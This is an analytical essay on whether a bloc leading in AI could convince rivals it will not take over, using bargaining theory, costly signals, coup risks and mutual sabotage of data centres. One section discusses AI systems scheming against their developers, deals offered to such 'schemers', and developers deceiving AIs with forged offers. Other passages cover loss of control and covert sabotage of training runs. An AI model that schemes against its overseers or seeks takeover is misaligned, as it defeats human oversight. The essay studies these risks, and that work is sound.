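# Can a faction bent on power persuade its rivals that it will not take over?

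## The question and the concepts it needs

Three blocs hold the world's capacity to build and run advanced AI, in the form of chips, data centres, electricity and engineers. Bloc A has 45 percent, bloc B 30 percent and bloc C 25 percent. A's leaders announce that they will never use their lead against the other two. B and C must decide whether to believe them before anyone knows how large the lead will become.

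Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth, and the power shifts that follow from it, as a cause of war. AI could make such a shift sudden and final. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. On that view, a modest initial lead is enough, because once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the bloc with the better systems improves them faster and the gap widens.

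There are two related questions about A. If A's rulers want to dominate, can they persuade B and C otherwise while secretly extending their lead? And if they are peaceful, can they prove it?

The figures 45, 30 and 25 are made up. According to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that draws on data from the research institute Epoch AI, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's frontier AI computing power and China about 15 percent. The American lead looks much smaller when measured in time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The invented split is more even than the real one so that B and C together outweigh A. A therefore probably could not overpower them today even if it wanted to, and its promise is about a later time when it might be able to.

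### Blocs, factions and takeover

A *bloc* is a state, company or alliance that acts as one competitor in the race. The *leader* is the bloc that is ahead in powerful AI, or that the others expect to be ahead. Here, the leader is A. *Powerful AI* means systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks.

A *takeover* ends the other blocs' ability to govern or defend themselves, by force or otherwise. A cyberattack that disabled B's military would count, as would an influence operation that left B with a government chosen by A. Growing richer than B or driving a hard bargain over trade would not count. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls much the same thing "trampling", by which it means a state exploiting its AI lead to undermine another country's survival.

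A *power-maximizing faction* is a leader, or a group that controls one, that would take over if it could do so without losing too much. A *peaceful faction* is a leader that would leave its rivals their independence even if it could take over. Both definitions depend on what the faction would do in circumstances that have not arisen. A power-maximizing faction may keep the peace for decades because it would lose too much in a war, and during that time it may look just like a peaceful one. Game theorists use the word *type* for what a player really wants and the others cannot observe. B and C can only guess at A's type, even though they can count some of its data centres.

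A *decisive strategic advantage* would separate the two. It is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. People who expect AI to confer one point to cyberattacks that disable an enemy's power to retaliate, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, and factories that multiply faster than any rival's. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explicitly defines the lead relative to the opposition, so a technology that would have sufficed for world domination in the year 1000 might not suffice now. It also distinguishes domination from destruction, so A would not have a decisive advantage if it could wreck B and C but would suffer the same in return. Researchers dispute whether AI could give anyone such a lead, but B and C have to plan around their fears as well as the facts.

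All this assumes that A's people would stay in control of what they build. Amadori and colleagues treat this assumption as the main difference between the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine, whose adherents expect superintelligent AI to escape human control altogether. If those adherents are right, A's intentions matter much less.

The faction could be a government, a company or a small group inside either. Companies are included because, by Epoch AI's calculation, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Patell and Guest add that in the United States private firms, more than the government, now appear to have both the drive and the means to build powerful AI. They still direct most of their proposals at the government, since the military would presumably carry out any trampling,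 but they doubt that the government and the firms will stay separate. The US government already buys AI from these firms for military use. Rivals may also believe the two are more closely linked than they are. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw it as a sign of American state power.

A small group is the hardest case to reason about. A head of government with a few advisers, or a handful of executives, might control the decisive systems without sharing the aims of the bloc around them. A's diplomat could then sincerely deliver a promise that the group may not intend to keep. The group would also judge losses differently from the country it belongs to. If the group gains from a takeover while soldiers and citizens suffer the fighting, it may count even heavy losses as an "acceptable cost".

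### Lies, secrets and lapsed promises

People who distrust A's announcement may have quite different failures in mind, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

A may be *lying about its aims*. Its rulers promise not to take over while already intending to do so later.

A may be *hiding its capabilities*, such as a system better than any it admits to having or a data centre that nobody else knows about. Either type of leader might do this. A peaceful leader has ordinary reasons for secrecy, since it does not want competitors to copy its methods and may fear that B will strike if B learns how far ahead it is. A power-maximizing leader could be open about its machines and lie only about what they are for. If B's inspectors find an undeclared data centre, they have caught A in a deception, but they still have to work out what A wanted it for.

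Or A may make a *sincere promise that later lapses*. Patell and Guest discuss this as the type shift problem: a state's aims can change, because new people take office or because the same people come to want different things. Rivals may well suspect that dominance grows more attractive as it comes within reach. A perfect lie detector, applied to A's whole cabinet on the day of the announcement, would expose lies about A's current aims but would miss this failure, because no official has lied.

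### Why rivals fight when a bargain would suit both

If A is stronger and everyone knows it, B and C could in principle concede what A would win in a war and spare all three the fighting. The standard account of why such bargains fail is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. He asked what could lead states to war even when their leaders are rational and each state acts as a single agent.

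He began by showing that, because fighting is costly, there is nearly always a settlement that both sides prefer to war. Suppose two parties can either divide 100 dollars or fight for the whole sum. Each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each of them 20 dollars. War is then worth 50 minus 20, or 30 dollars, to each side, so any split from 31/69 to 69/31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, let the whole stake count as 1, let A win with probability p, and let war cost A an amount a and B an amount b. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both do better than war under any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b.

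Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still miss it. (He allowed for a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, but thought it weaker, because states can usually add money or other issues to the deal.)

The first reason is *private information together with a motive to misrepresent it*. If each party in the 100-dollar example is sure that it would win, each values war at 80 dollars, and no split can satisfy both. Sharing information honestly would solve this, but each side gains by misrepresenting what it knows. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders refused to make real concessions because they were almost certain that they would beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. He had better intelligence than the Russians, and Japanese leaders knew how much their army had improved.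 They could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia to prevent it.

Fearon also proved a result about *cheap talk* that bears directly on A's announcement. Cheap talk is game theorists' term for statements that a speaker can make and break without penalty. In Fearon's model, one state's cheap talk about what it would fight for does not change its rival's demands or the risk of war. The speaker would say whatever brought the best treatment, true or not, so the listener learns nothing. States in that model are tempted to look tougher than they are, whereas A is tempted to look milder. Fearon also gives an example of a state trying to look milder. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Berlin backed Austria's plans against Serbia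 because he did not want Germany to appear the aggressor.

AI probably makes the information problem worse. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. B and C may therefore misjudge A's strength as well as its aims. A side that lacks this information faces what Powell (2006) describes as a trade-off between risk and return. The more it offers, the more likely it is to avert war, but the less it keeps.

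The second reason is the *commitment problem*: a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it will later have reason to break. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than fight openly. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. Repeated dealings do not build trust here either, because a gunslinger who is cheated is dead and cannot retaliate.

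The same logic applies to a rival that is growing stronger. An example with invented numbers, put through Fearon's formulas, shows how strong the incentive to go to war can be. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 unit a year, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it for good. Each values next year's income at nine tenths of this year's, and war would cost B half a unit. The two are evenly matched this year, but from next year on A would win nine times out of ten.

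- If B fights now, it has an even chance at a stream of income worth 10 units in all, less the cost of war: 4.5 units.
- If B waits, the most A can offer this year is everything, which is 1 unit. From next year A can demand 95 percent, because B would rather accept 5 percent than fight on those odds. B's remaining income is worth 0.45, which makes 1.45 units in total.

So B attacks, even though an even split for ever would have been worth 5 units to each side, more than either could expect from war. The deal fails because A cannot commit to not asking for more once it is stronger. Fearon's general condition for attack is d·p₂ − p₁ > b(1 − d)², where d is the discount factor (0.9 here), p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and b is again B's cost of war. Roughly, war becomes rational when B's coming decline is large relative to its cost of war.

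In this example, B knows exactly what A wants and how strong A will be. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a later attack. Complete openness about present aims and capabilities would therefore not remove the commitment problem, which makes it harder to solve than the information problem. The commitment problem also arises with leaders who are peaceful in the sense defined above. Even if A had no intention of ending B's independence, B could expect A to use its strength in every negotiation, and might find that prospect bad enough to fight over. In the race for powerful AI, the two problems probably occur together, because B and C do not know A's type, and even if they did, they could not be sure that it would last.

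### The two errors

B and C can *trust a deceiver*. They hold back, A's lead becomes decisive, and A takes over. B and C lose their independence, and A can keep them from regaining it, because a decisive strategic advantage is by definition one that its holder can sustain. A state cheated by a trading partner, by contrast, can retaliate next year or find other partners.

Or they can *attack a peaceful leader*. *Preventive action* means sabotage, embargo or attack meant to stop a rival before its lead becomes decisive, and against a peaceful A all of it is waste. Patell and Guest expect a preventive war between near-equals to be extremely damaging even for a side with good chances of winning, and they think a state that fears for its survival might risk nuclear escalation. B and C would also lose whatever a peaceful A would have shared, such as progress against disease. Milder measures do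 less harm, but an embargo that fails to stop A could well discredit the people inside A who argued for restraint.

Misplaced trust harms B and C, but a mistaken attack harms A as well, so even a wholly selfish A has a reason to want B and C to believe it. Rivals who trust a deceiver discover their mistake too late to do anything about it, while rivals who stop a peaceful leader may never discover theirs, because A never reaches the point at which it would have shown restraint.

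There are four positions on how this is likely to go. Some people think deception works, because a power-maximizing leader can copy any gesture a peaceful one would make. Others expect B and C to suspect A whatever it says, and to act before its lead becomes decisive. A third, more hopeful view is that a peaceful leader can prove its intentions by taking steps that a deceiver could not copy without giving up too much. The fourth is that AI systems themselves could act as guarantors, monitoring and enforcing an agreement between rivals who have no other reason to trust each other.

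## The case that deception works because peaceful gestures can be copied

A leader that plans a takeover can look peaceful by working out what a peaceful leader would do in its place and doing that. If A's rulers were peaceful, they would say so, keep trading, sign agreements and perhaps pay for an expensive gesture of goodwill. Rulers who want to dominate can do all of this too, until their lead is large enough. Game theorists call this *pooling*. Both types behave alike, so B and C learn nothing about A's type from what A does.

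### Why talk leaves the rivals where they started

Some cheap talk is believable. When two drivers meet on a narrow road and one shouts that she will keep left, the other can believe her, because a crash would hurt them both. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that talk generally leads people to good outcomes and the view that it is never credible. Roughly, a statement is credible if the speaker would want it believed only when it is true. The driver's statement passes this test, since she would not want to be believed if she planned to keep right. A's claim to be peaceful fails it, because a power-maximizing A wants B and C to hold back at least as much as a peaceful A does. Both types therefore make the same announcement.

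Fearon's conclusion that the listener learns nothing from cheap talk applies most clearly between outright opponents. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, explains that any information that helped the listener would hurt the speaker. In equilibrium, where each player does as well as possible given what the other is doing, the listener ignores the message.

Yet people often deceive their enemies, as Crawford points out. In 1944 the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, the Germans put too much of their defence at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. He admits that the real history was much more complicated. His other example comes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Kongming lights campfires on the road where he is lying in wait. His fleeing enemy, Cao Cao, is very suspicious but is still fooled. He assumes that the fires are a bluff, takes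 that road and is caught.

A and its rivals all three want to avoid a war, so they are not pure enemies. Their position is closer to another of Crawford's cases, Henry Blodget, a stock analyst at Merrill Lynch. Blodget and his investors both preferred good advice to bad, other things equal, but he also had a reason to please the firms he rated, and investors could have guessed at this motive. According to the regulators' complaint, he kept publicly recommending one internet company while disparaging it in private e-mails, as its shares fell from about 23 dollars to under 5.

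Equilibrium theory has trouble with such cases because it assumes both that players are rational and that their beliefs about each other's strategies fit together. Crawford considers the second assumption much stronger. B and C have never dealt with a bloc on the verge of decisive power, so there is little reason to expect their beliefs about A's strategy to be accurate. But the argument that deception works does not depend on B and C making mistakes.

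### When rivals choose to wait

The payoffs below, like the figures of 45, 30 and 25 percent, are invented for illustration. B and C act together and must choose between stopping A now and waiting.

| What happens | Leader's payoff | Rivals' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals stop the leader early | 30 | 40 |
| Rivals wait and peace holds | 60 | 60 |
| Rivals wait and the leader takes over | 100 | 0 |

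Only a power-maximizing leader would choose the last row. Let q be the probability that B and C assign to A being such a leader. Stopping A gives them 40 for certain. Waiting gives them 60 if A is peaceful and 0 otherwise, for an average of 60(1 − q). Waiting is therefore at least as good as stopping A when 60(1 − q) ≥ 40, which means q is at most one third.

Suppose they put q at one in five. Waiting is then worth 48 to them, so they wait. They know that one leader in five would take over, but they accept that risk because they do not want to attack the other four. If A is the one in five, it collects 100 and they are left with nothing. A deceiver can therefore succeed without changing their beliefs, as long as it does not stand out from the peaceful leaders.

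The threshold depends on how much the rivals would lose by stopping A. If preventive action would leave them with 20 instead of 40, they would wait even if q were two thirds. So anyone who thinks a war between nuclear powers would be ruinous should also think the rivals would tolerate a good deal of suspicion about A before starting one.

Doubts about the technology also help a deceiver. Patell and Guest list three things that America's adversaries may be unsure of: whether AI can confer a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to trample them. They regard these doubts as good news for a restrained America, which then has less to prove, but a deceiver has less to prove too. If B and C think there is only an even chance that A's lead will ever become decisive, they face half the risk of a takeover for any given q, and their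 threshold doubles from one third to two thirds.

The illustration is crude because real rivals have options between attacking and waiting, such as an embargo or a faster programme of their own, and can change course as they learn more. But it shows that a deceiver can succeed against opponents who make no mistakes, provided those opponents think deceivers are rare.

### Why paying up front does not help

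If words alone are not convincing, A could try a *costly signal*, an act meant to show intent through what the sender gives up to perform it. Such signals work in some crises. A state that mobilizes its troops spends money that a bluffer might not think worth spending, so its opponent learns something about its resolve. This depends on the honest party gaining more from being believed than a liar would.

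With promises of peace it is the other way round, because a deceiver gains more from being trusted than a peaceful leader does. In the illustration, a peaceful leader that wins its rivals' trust gets 60 instead of 30, a gain of 30, while a deceiver gets 100 instead of 30, a gain of 70. If A publicly burned 25 units of its own wealth to win that trust, a peaceful A would end up with 35 and a power-maximizing A with 75. Both results are better than 30, so either type would do it. If A had to burn 50, a peaceful A would be left with 10 and would rather face preventive action, but a deceiver would be left with 50 and would still go ahead. Such an extravagant gesture ought to make B and C more suspicious of A, if anything. Neither type would burn more than 70.

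Patell and Guest reach the same result in general form. In their model, state A is either restrained or aggressive and chooses an amount m to spend on a signal. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which lowers each side's payoff by c. If B holds back, A acquires a decisive advantage and may exploit it. Peace gives both states a payoff of zero, and exploitation gives an aggressive A an extra V_D but a restrained A nothing extra.

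They then look for a *separating equilibrium*, in which only the restrained type pays and B can therefore tell the two apart. Suppose there were one. B would attack any state that did not pay, so the aggressive type would get −c. By paying it could get V_D − m, which is better whenever m is less than V_D + c. The price would thus have to be above V_D + c to put the aggressive type off. But the restrained type only gains c from avoiding war, so it would never pay that much. No price works. (The illustration is a version of this with c at 30 and V_D at 40 for the leader, which gives the 70 found above.)

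The proof covers *sunk costs*, which the signaller pays at once and cannot get back. Patell and Guest also consider *installment costs*, which fall due later, whatever the signaller does in the meantime. The standard example is a military base in an allied country. Building it is a sunk cost, and its yearly upkeep is an installment cost. An aggressive state will accept the upkeep for the same reason it accepts the building costs, so installment costs do not help rivals tell aggressive states from peaceful ones either. In practice they may be worse signals than sunk costs, because a leader that has taken over can presumably stop paying.

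The result might not hold if the aggressive type had a further motive, such as fear that leaving its advantage unused would let a rival catch up. Patell and Guest add this motive to the model and find that there is still no separating equilibrium for sunk and installment costs.

The proof has a gap, though it may have little practical use. It assumes that war hurts both types equally. Suppose instead that a peaceful government, which answers to the people who would do the fighting, values being stopped at −20, while a power-hungry clique still values it at 30. Trust is now worth 80 to the peaceful government and 70 to the clique, so only the peaceful government would make a sacrifice of 75 to be trusted. It would prove its good intentions but end up at −15, almost as badly off as if it had been attacked.

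This argument applies only to sacrifices that A makes regardless of how it behaves later. It does not apply to penalties that A suffers only if it breaks a promise, or to steps that remove A's means of taking over. But these must still overcome the type shift problem and a second problem, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

### Promises that a stronger leader would have to keep

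The *power shift problem* is that B and C have to judge from A's signals today how A would act once it became dominant. Patell and Guest see two reasons why those signals may not help. One is that B and C may learn little from A's present conduct, since even a power-maximizing leader may keep the peace while its neighbours can hurt it.

Incentives also weaken as A grows more powerful. If A stakes a tenth of its annual output on its good behaviour and AI then doubles its economy every year, the stake will be worth about 0.3 percent of its output after five years. Losing it would have caused a recession on the day of signing, but would by then do little harm. Reputation may also matter less, because states mostly punish one another by withholding future cooperation, and a dominant A may not need any. Patell and Guest expect reputation to keep some influence, since even a dominant country might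 prefer leading an admiring world to ruling a resentful one, but they doubt that this would be enough.

The *type shift problem* arises even if B and C are certain that A is peaceful today. Patell and Guest let p be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gets its advantage. If B would lose c from war and V_B from a takeover, it holds back only if p is no more than c/V_B. In the illustration, the rivals lose 20 compared with peace if they stop A, and 60 if A takes over, so the limit is again one third. Small yearly risks can add up to more than that. If A has a 5 percent chance each year of turning aggressive for good, the total chance passes one third in the eighth year.

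When B and C are unsure of A's present type, they can tolerate less risk that a peaceful A will change. If they start with a q of one in five, that risk can be at most one in six.

Both problems make honest promises harder to believe, but they also help a deceiver by weakening the tests that might otherwise have told the two types apart. Type shifts also make takeover possible without any pretence, because a group that seizes control of a peaceful bloc inherits the trust its predecessors sincerely earned over many years. *AI-enabled coups*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this might happen: the leading project's chief executives or government overseers could demand exclusive access to its strongest systems on grounds of security or productivity. B and C might not notice that the people they had learned to trust were no longer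 in charge.

### Every honest offer has a deceptive twin

People who work on AI safety face a version of the copying problem. Some want to offer AI systems that might otherwise work against their developers payment for honest work or a confession. According to Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, such deals might lead an AI to warn about security holes or refrain from trying to take over the company. They are most likely to be useful if the AI has some basic trust that its developers aren't constructing elaborate lies around the offer.

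In 2025 the "strategy-stealing" argument against such deals was in circulation. Picture a company that suspects its AI of having aims of its own. Someone proposes to promise it shares, payable in ten years if a panel of judges finds that it followed its instructions. A colleague asks why they should really hand over the shares. The company controls everything that the AI sees. It can show the AI a forged contract and train it on invented reports of earlier deals that the company honoured. The argument then runs as follows:

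1. For every honest offer there is a deceptive one that the AI cannot tell apart from it.
2. The AI therefore behaves the same way under both.
3. The deceptive offer costs the company less.
4. A rational company chooses the cheaper of two offers that produce the same behaviour.

So the company never makes an honest offer. An AI clever enough to follow this reasoning will not believe any offer, so the forged contract does not work either.

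The first premise is open to doubt. Convincing forgeries are hard to make, and an AI might ask for evidence that the company cannot easily fake, such as the involvement of an outsider whose writing style it knows well. But the AI would have reason to be wary. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, who worries that developers have a particular incentive to trick their systems into revealing bad intentions. Researchers already place AI systems in simulated situations without telling them that the situations are simulated.

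If A takes the company's place and B and C take the AI's, parts of the argument still hold. The deceptive twin no longer has an easier task at the outset, because a leader that fakes a gesture must still make it and must also hide its other activities. Its advantage is instead a larger gain at the end. The first premise is weaker because A does not control what B and C see. They have satellites, spies and perhaps defectors from A, although how much these would find is uncertain. The fourth premise is false for some leaders, since a peaceful leader, by definition, would not prefer to take over, whereas the company in the story would always prefer to keep its shares. The argument then supports a more modest conclusion than the original, that some promises of peace are sincere but B and C cannot tell which.

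The argument's last point does apply to the race between blocs. Deception fails if everyone expects it, so a power-maximizing leader is believable only if other leaders are sincere when they promise peace. With the payoffs above, there must be at least two peaceful leaders for every power-maximizing one.

The usual reply to the strategy-stealing argument is that it treats each deal as the only one. If the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, with no fixed last round, a party that cheats loses the benefits of all later deals, so honesty can be the better policy even for a selfish player. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled how one party decides whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or useful service, and this can support long arrangements without a binding contract. Those who favour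 deals with AI systems want to build such a record. In one experiment that Transformer describes, researchers from Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic offered the model Claude 3 Opus the chance to object openly to tasks it disliked, with up to 4,000 dollars for causes of its choice. It accepted more than three quarters of the time, and the researchers donated the money.

A good record would reassure B and C too, as long as some deceivers lack patience. Suppose they start with a q of 40 percent, which is too high for them to wait, but they cannot act yet. Suppose also that a power-maximizing leader has a one-in-five chance each year of giving itself away. If A keeps its word for five years, their estimate should fall to about 18 percent, and they will then choose to wait. They are right to lower it, because most leaders with such a record are peaceful, but the remaining deceivers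 are the patient ones. If no deceiver ever slips, five years of good behaviour give B and C no reason to change their estimate.

Sobel also describes when it is worth exploiting a reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find a similar pattern when there is no goodwill to begin with. They consider a spy who is known to be an adversary and may have secret intelligence about a target. The spy leaves the intelligence unused for a while to seem ignorant, which makes the target less guarded. A leader with a hidden advantage in AI would have the same reason to lose a few arguments it could have won.

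Repeated dealings with A protect B and C least when the stakes are highest. A's early promises will probably concern small things, and B and C cannot retaliate after a takeover, just as the cheated gunslinger in Fearon's example cannot.

### Dominance without a broken promise

In every scenario so far, A eventually breaks its word. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without aggression or violating any international norm. He calls his conclusions tentative.

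For the past few generations, countries have roughly doubled their output every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and at equal growth rates it would still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson expects growth to accelerate once machines can do both mental and physical work, because output could then pay for more machine workers, which would produce more output. He notes that most economists do not expect such an acceleration. If growth did accelerate in this way, a bigger economy would grow faster than a smaller one, so its proportional lead would widen.

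His formula for an economy that starts at size Y₀ is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where k sets the pace of growth. Y(t) becomes infinite after a finite time, so the formula can only describe a limited period. Suppose the economies of A, B and C start at 45, 30 and 25, matching their shares of AI capacity, and k is set so that A's economy doubles in the first five years. If they grow separately, A produces 67 percent of the total after eight years.

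If B and C trade freely, however, they grow like a single economy of 55, and after the same eight years they produce 92 percent of output together. Davidson's first condition is therefore that the leader, or a trading bloc around it, must begin with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter today, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson finds it plausible that a lead in AI would take the United States past half on its own, and points out that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution.

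His second condition is that the leader is willing to accept temporary losses. No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips in particular depend on suppliers in many places. A leader that cut itself off would have to rebuild whole industries. Davidson thinks it might do so gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get trade terms that preserve its lead. If economies start doubling every few months, even a severe setback would soon be over.

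The objection he takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Copying is easier than discovery, which is why Japan and China could grow so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. Rivals can take apart any robot they can buy, and they can train their own systems on the answers of any AI that is for sale. A's companies also wouldn't want to keep their inventions at home, because most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. An AI company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would then be in Germany, and the next generation would be built there too.

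So the leader also has to be well coordinated internally and try hard to stop its technology from spreading, even though this means giving up profitable sales. Davidson can imagine two ways this might happen. An American-led group of allies might extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy.

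Critics of the diffusion objection reply that leaks will become rarer once AIs do the research. Spies get secrets by recruiting people, and few people would still know them. Human engineers would also take as long as ever to reverse-engineer a foreign product. If the leader's research runs at a hundred times the human pace, it makes fifty years of ordinary progress in six months, so a copy that takes six months to build would be obsolete by the time it worked.

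This argument is convincing if the followers have only human engineers. If they have capable AI systems of their own, or can rent the leader's, copying speeds up too. Much technology also spreads through sales and publications, which continue unless somebody stops them. Who is right therefore depends on how far behind the followers' AI is, and whether the leader's factories can multiply before the followers catch up. Nobody knows either yet, though a small group in full control of the leading bloc could block sales and publications more easily than an ordinary government could.

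A could follow this path to its end without breaking its promise, because growing richer than one's rivals is not a takeover. It could also make its lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country with 90 percent of world output could use its temporary lead to claim most of the solar system's resources. The other countries would have good reason to object, but he mentions that the leader might overcome their objections by credibly committing to respect their sovereignty. In that case, a promise of peace that A made in good faith and kept would help it reach a position from which it could safely break the promise later.

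B and C would have trouble recognizing this path because most of it looks like ordinary success. A peaceful leader would also grow quickly and guard its best technology. A power-maximizing leader might give itself away only by persistently refusing trades that would make it richer. Even that has an innocent explanation, since governments already restrict exports of AI chips and say they do so for their own security.

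## The case that rivals will suspect the leader and act first

If B and C think that any bloc about to become strong enough to take over is a threat, whatever its rulers intend, they do not need to work out what A wants. They will try to stop it while they still can. Imitating a peaceful leader would then not help a deceiver, because B and C would not trust a peaceful leader either.

### Judging rivals by what they could do

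This is an old argument among realists, the scholars of international relations who explain what states do mainly by their power and their fear of one another. John Mearsheimer, probably the best-known living realist, argues that there is no world government to protect states, that every great power can seriously harm the others, and that none can be certain what the others intend now or will intend in ten years. A state that wants to survive therefore judges its rivals by what they could do.

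Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.) In their view, states compete because they have to protect themselves, even if none of them wants to dominate. They add that B and C have reason for alarm whatever A's aims are, because A might lose control of its own AI. A vastly superior system would endanger A's rivals whether or not A kept control of it. B could therefore want to stop A even if it were fully convinced that A is peaceful.

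This is probably the strongest point in the position. Promises, gestures and a long record of good behaviour are evidence about the leader's aims, but they do nothing to rule out an accident.

The realist premise is more doubtful, because states do care about intentions. Britain has many more nuclear warheads than North Korea, but Washington worries about North Korea's. Britain also let the United States overtake it as the leading world power without a fight. A realist can answer that neither case involved a lead that would have let its holder permanently do as it liked with everyone else. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on how likely such a lead is. Even if B and C suspect the leader, with the payoffs used earlier they would still wait unless they put the chance that it is power-maximizing above one third.

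### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think each superpower threatens to disable any rival's AI project that looks like a bid for dominance or a serious risk of losing control, and that this threat deters them all from making such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They claim that it is already the default situation and needs no treaty, only a shared recognition that it exists.

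The threats escalate in steps, starting with espionage. A single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the office messaging program Slack might be enough to spy on most companies. The next step is covert sabotage, in which a bribed or blackmailed insider tampers with the training data, or hackers secretly spoil a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. If that fails, the attacker can openly target a data centre's cooling or the power plant beside it, then use missiles and, as a last resort, threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that an attacker would need to use missiles.

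All this works best against a project that is large and easy to find. A secret compound in the desert would show up on satellite images, and no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues even want states to agree not to fortify their data centres so that each side stays vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they agreed to limit their missile defences.

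The proposal quickly drew criticism. In April 2025 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what would have to change for mutual sabotage to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite both sides and consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would work.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence seems weak in one respect. Everybody can recognize a nuclear attack, and retaliation comes afterwards. Under MAIM, B has to strike before A has done any harm, based on what B believes A's computers are working on. Somebody has to decide which training run warrants a strike, and Hendrycks and colleagues list setting such thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no clean technical solution.

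Covert sabotage also fails to deter A if A mistakes it for an ordinary bug. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it helps a saboteur avoid detection. But A's engineers will fix the fault and carry on, and B may not know whether the attack worked. To deter A, B must at some point do something A will notice, and from then on B risks a war.

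MAIM also becomes less reliable as AI gets cheaper to build. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will in the long run let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, and then there may be no conspicuous building to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues also see the standoff as temporary, and hope it will push states towards inspections that let rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

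### Would anyone go to war over a data centre?

States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes started preventive wars, and at other times have considered attacking but held back. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries acquired nuclear weapons.

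Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) give several reasons to doubt that AI would be different. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Above all, the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over something that looks as harmless as training software.

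But they also point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. A race could also turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war that neither side had planned, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there and China and the United States already dispute its status.

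So far, the facts do not fit the prediction well. American leaders have hardly tried to reassure anyone. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States will stay ahead of China and everybody else. Even so, Rendall and colleagues do not find China obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence, let alone preparing to bomb data centres. The United States has also allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions, which would be surprising if it feared for its survival.

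Rivals may have little time to act if they become alarmed only when the danger is obvious, as defenders of this position can argue they will. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. If A alone had such a system, B would fall nine years further behind in that year. Within months, B's government would have to notice the danger, agree on what was happening and decide on an attack that might lead to nuclear war. It would have more time if it started a year earlier, but it probably wouldn't yet have the evidence to convince its own generals.

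So predictions that rivals will certainly strike look overconfident. A campaign of espionage and minor sabotage seems much more likely than open war, and it might slow A down without stopping it.

### Could any lead overcome nuclear weapons?

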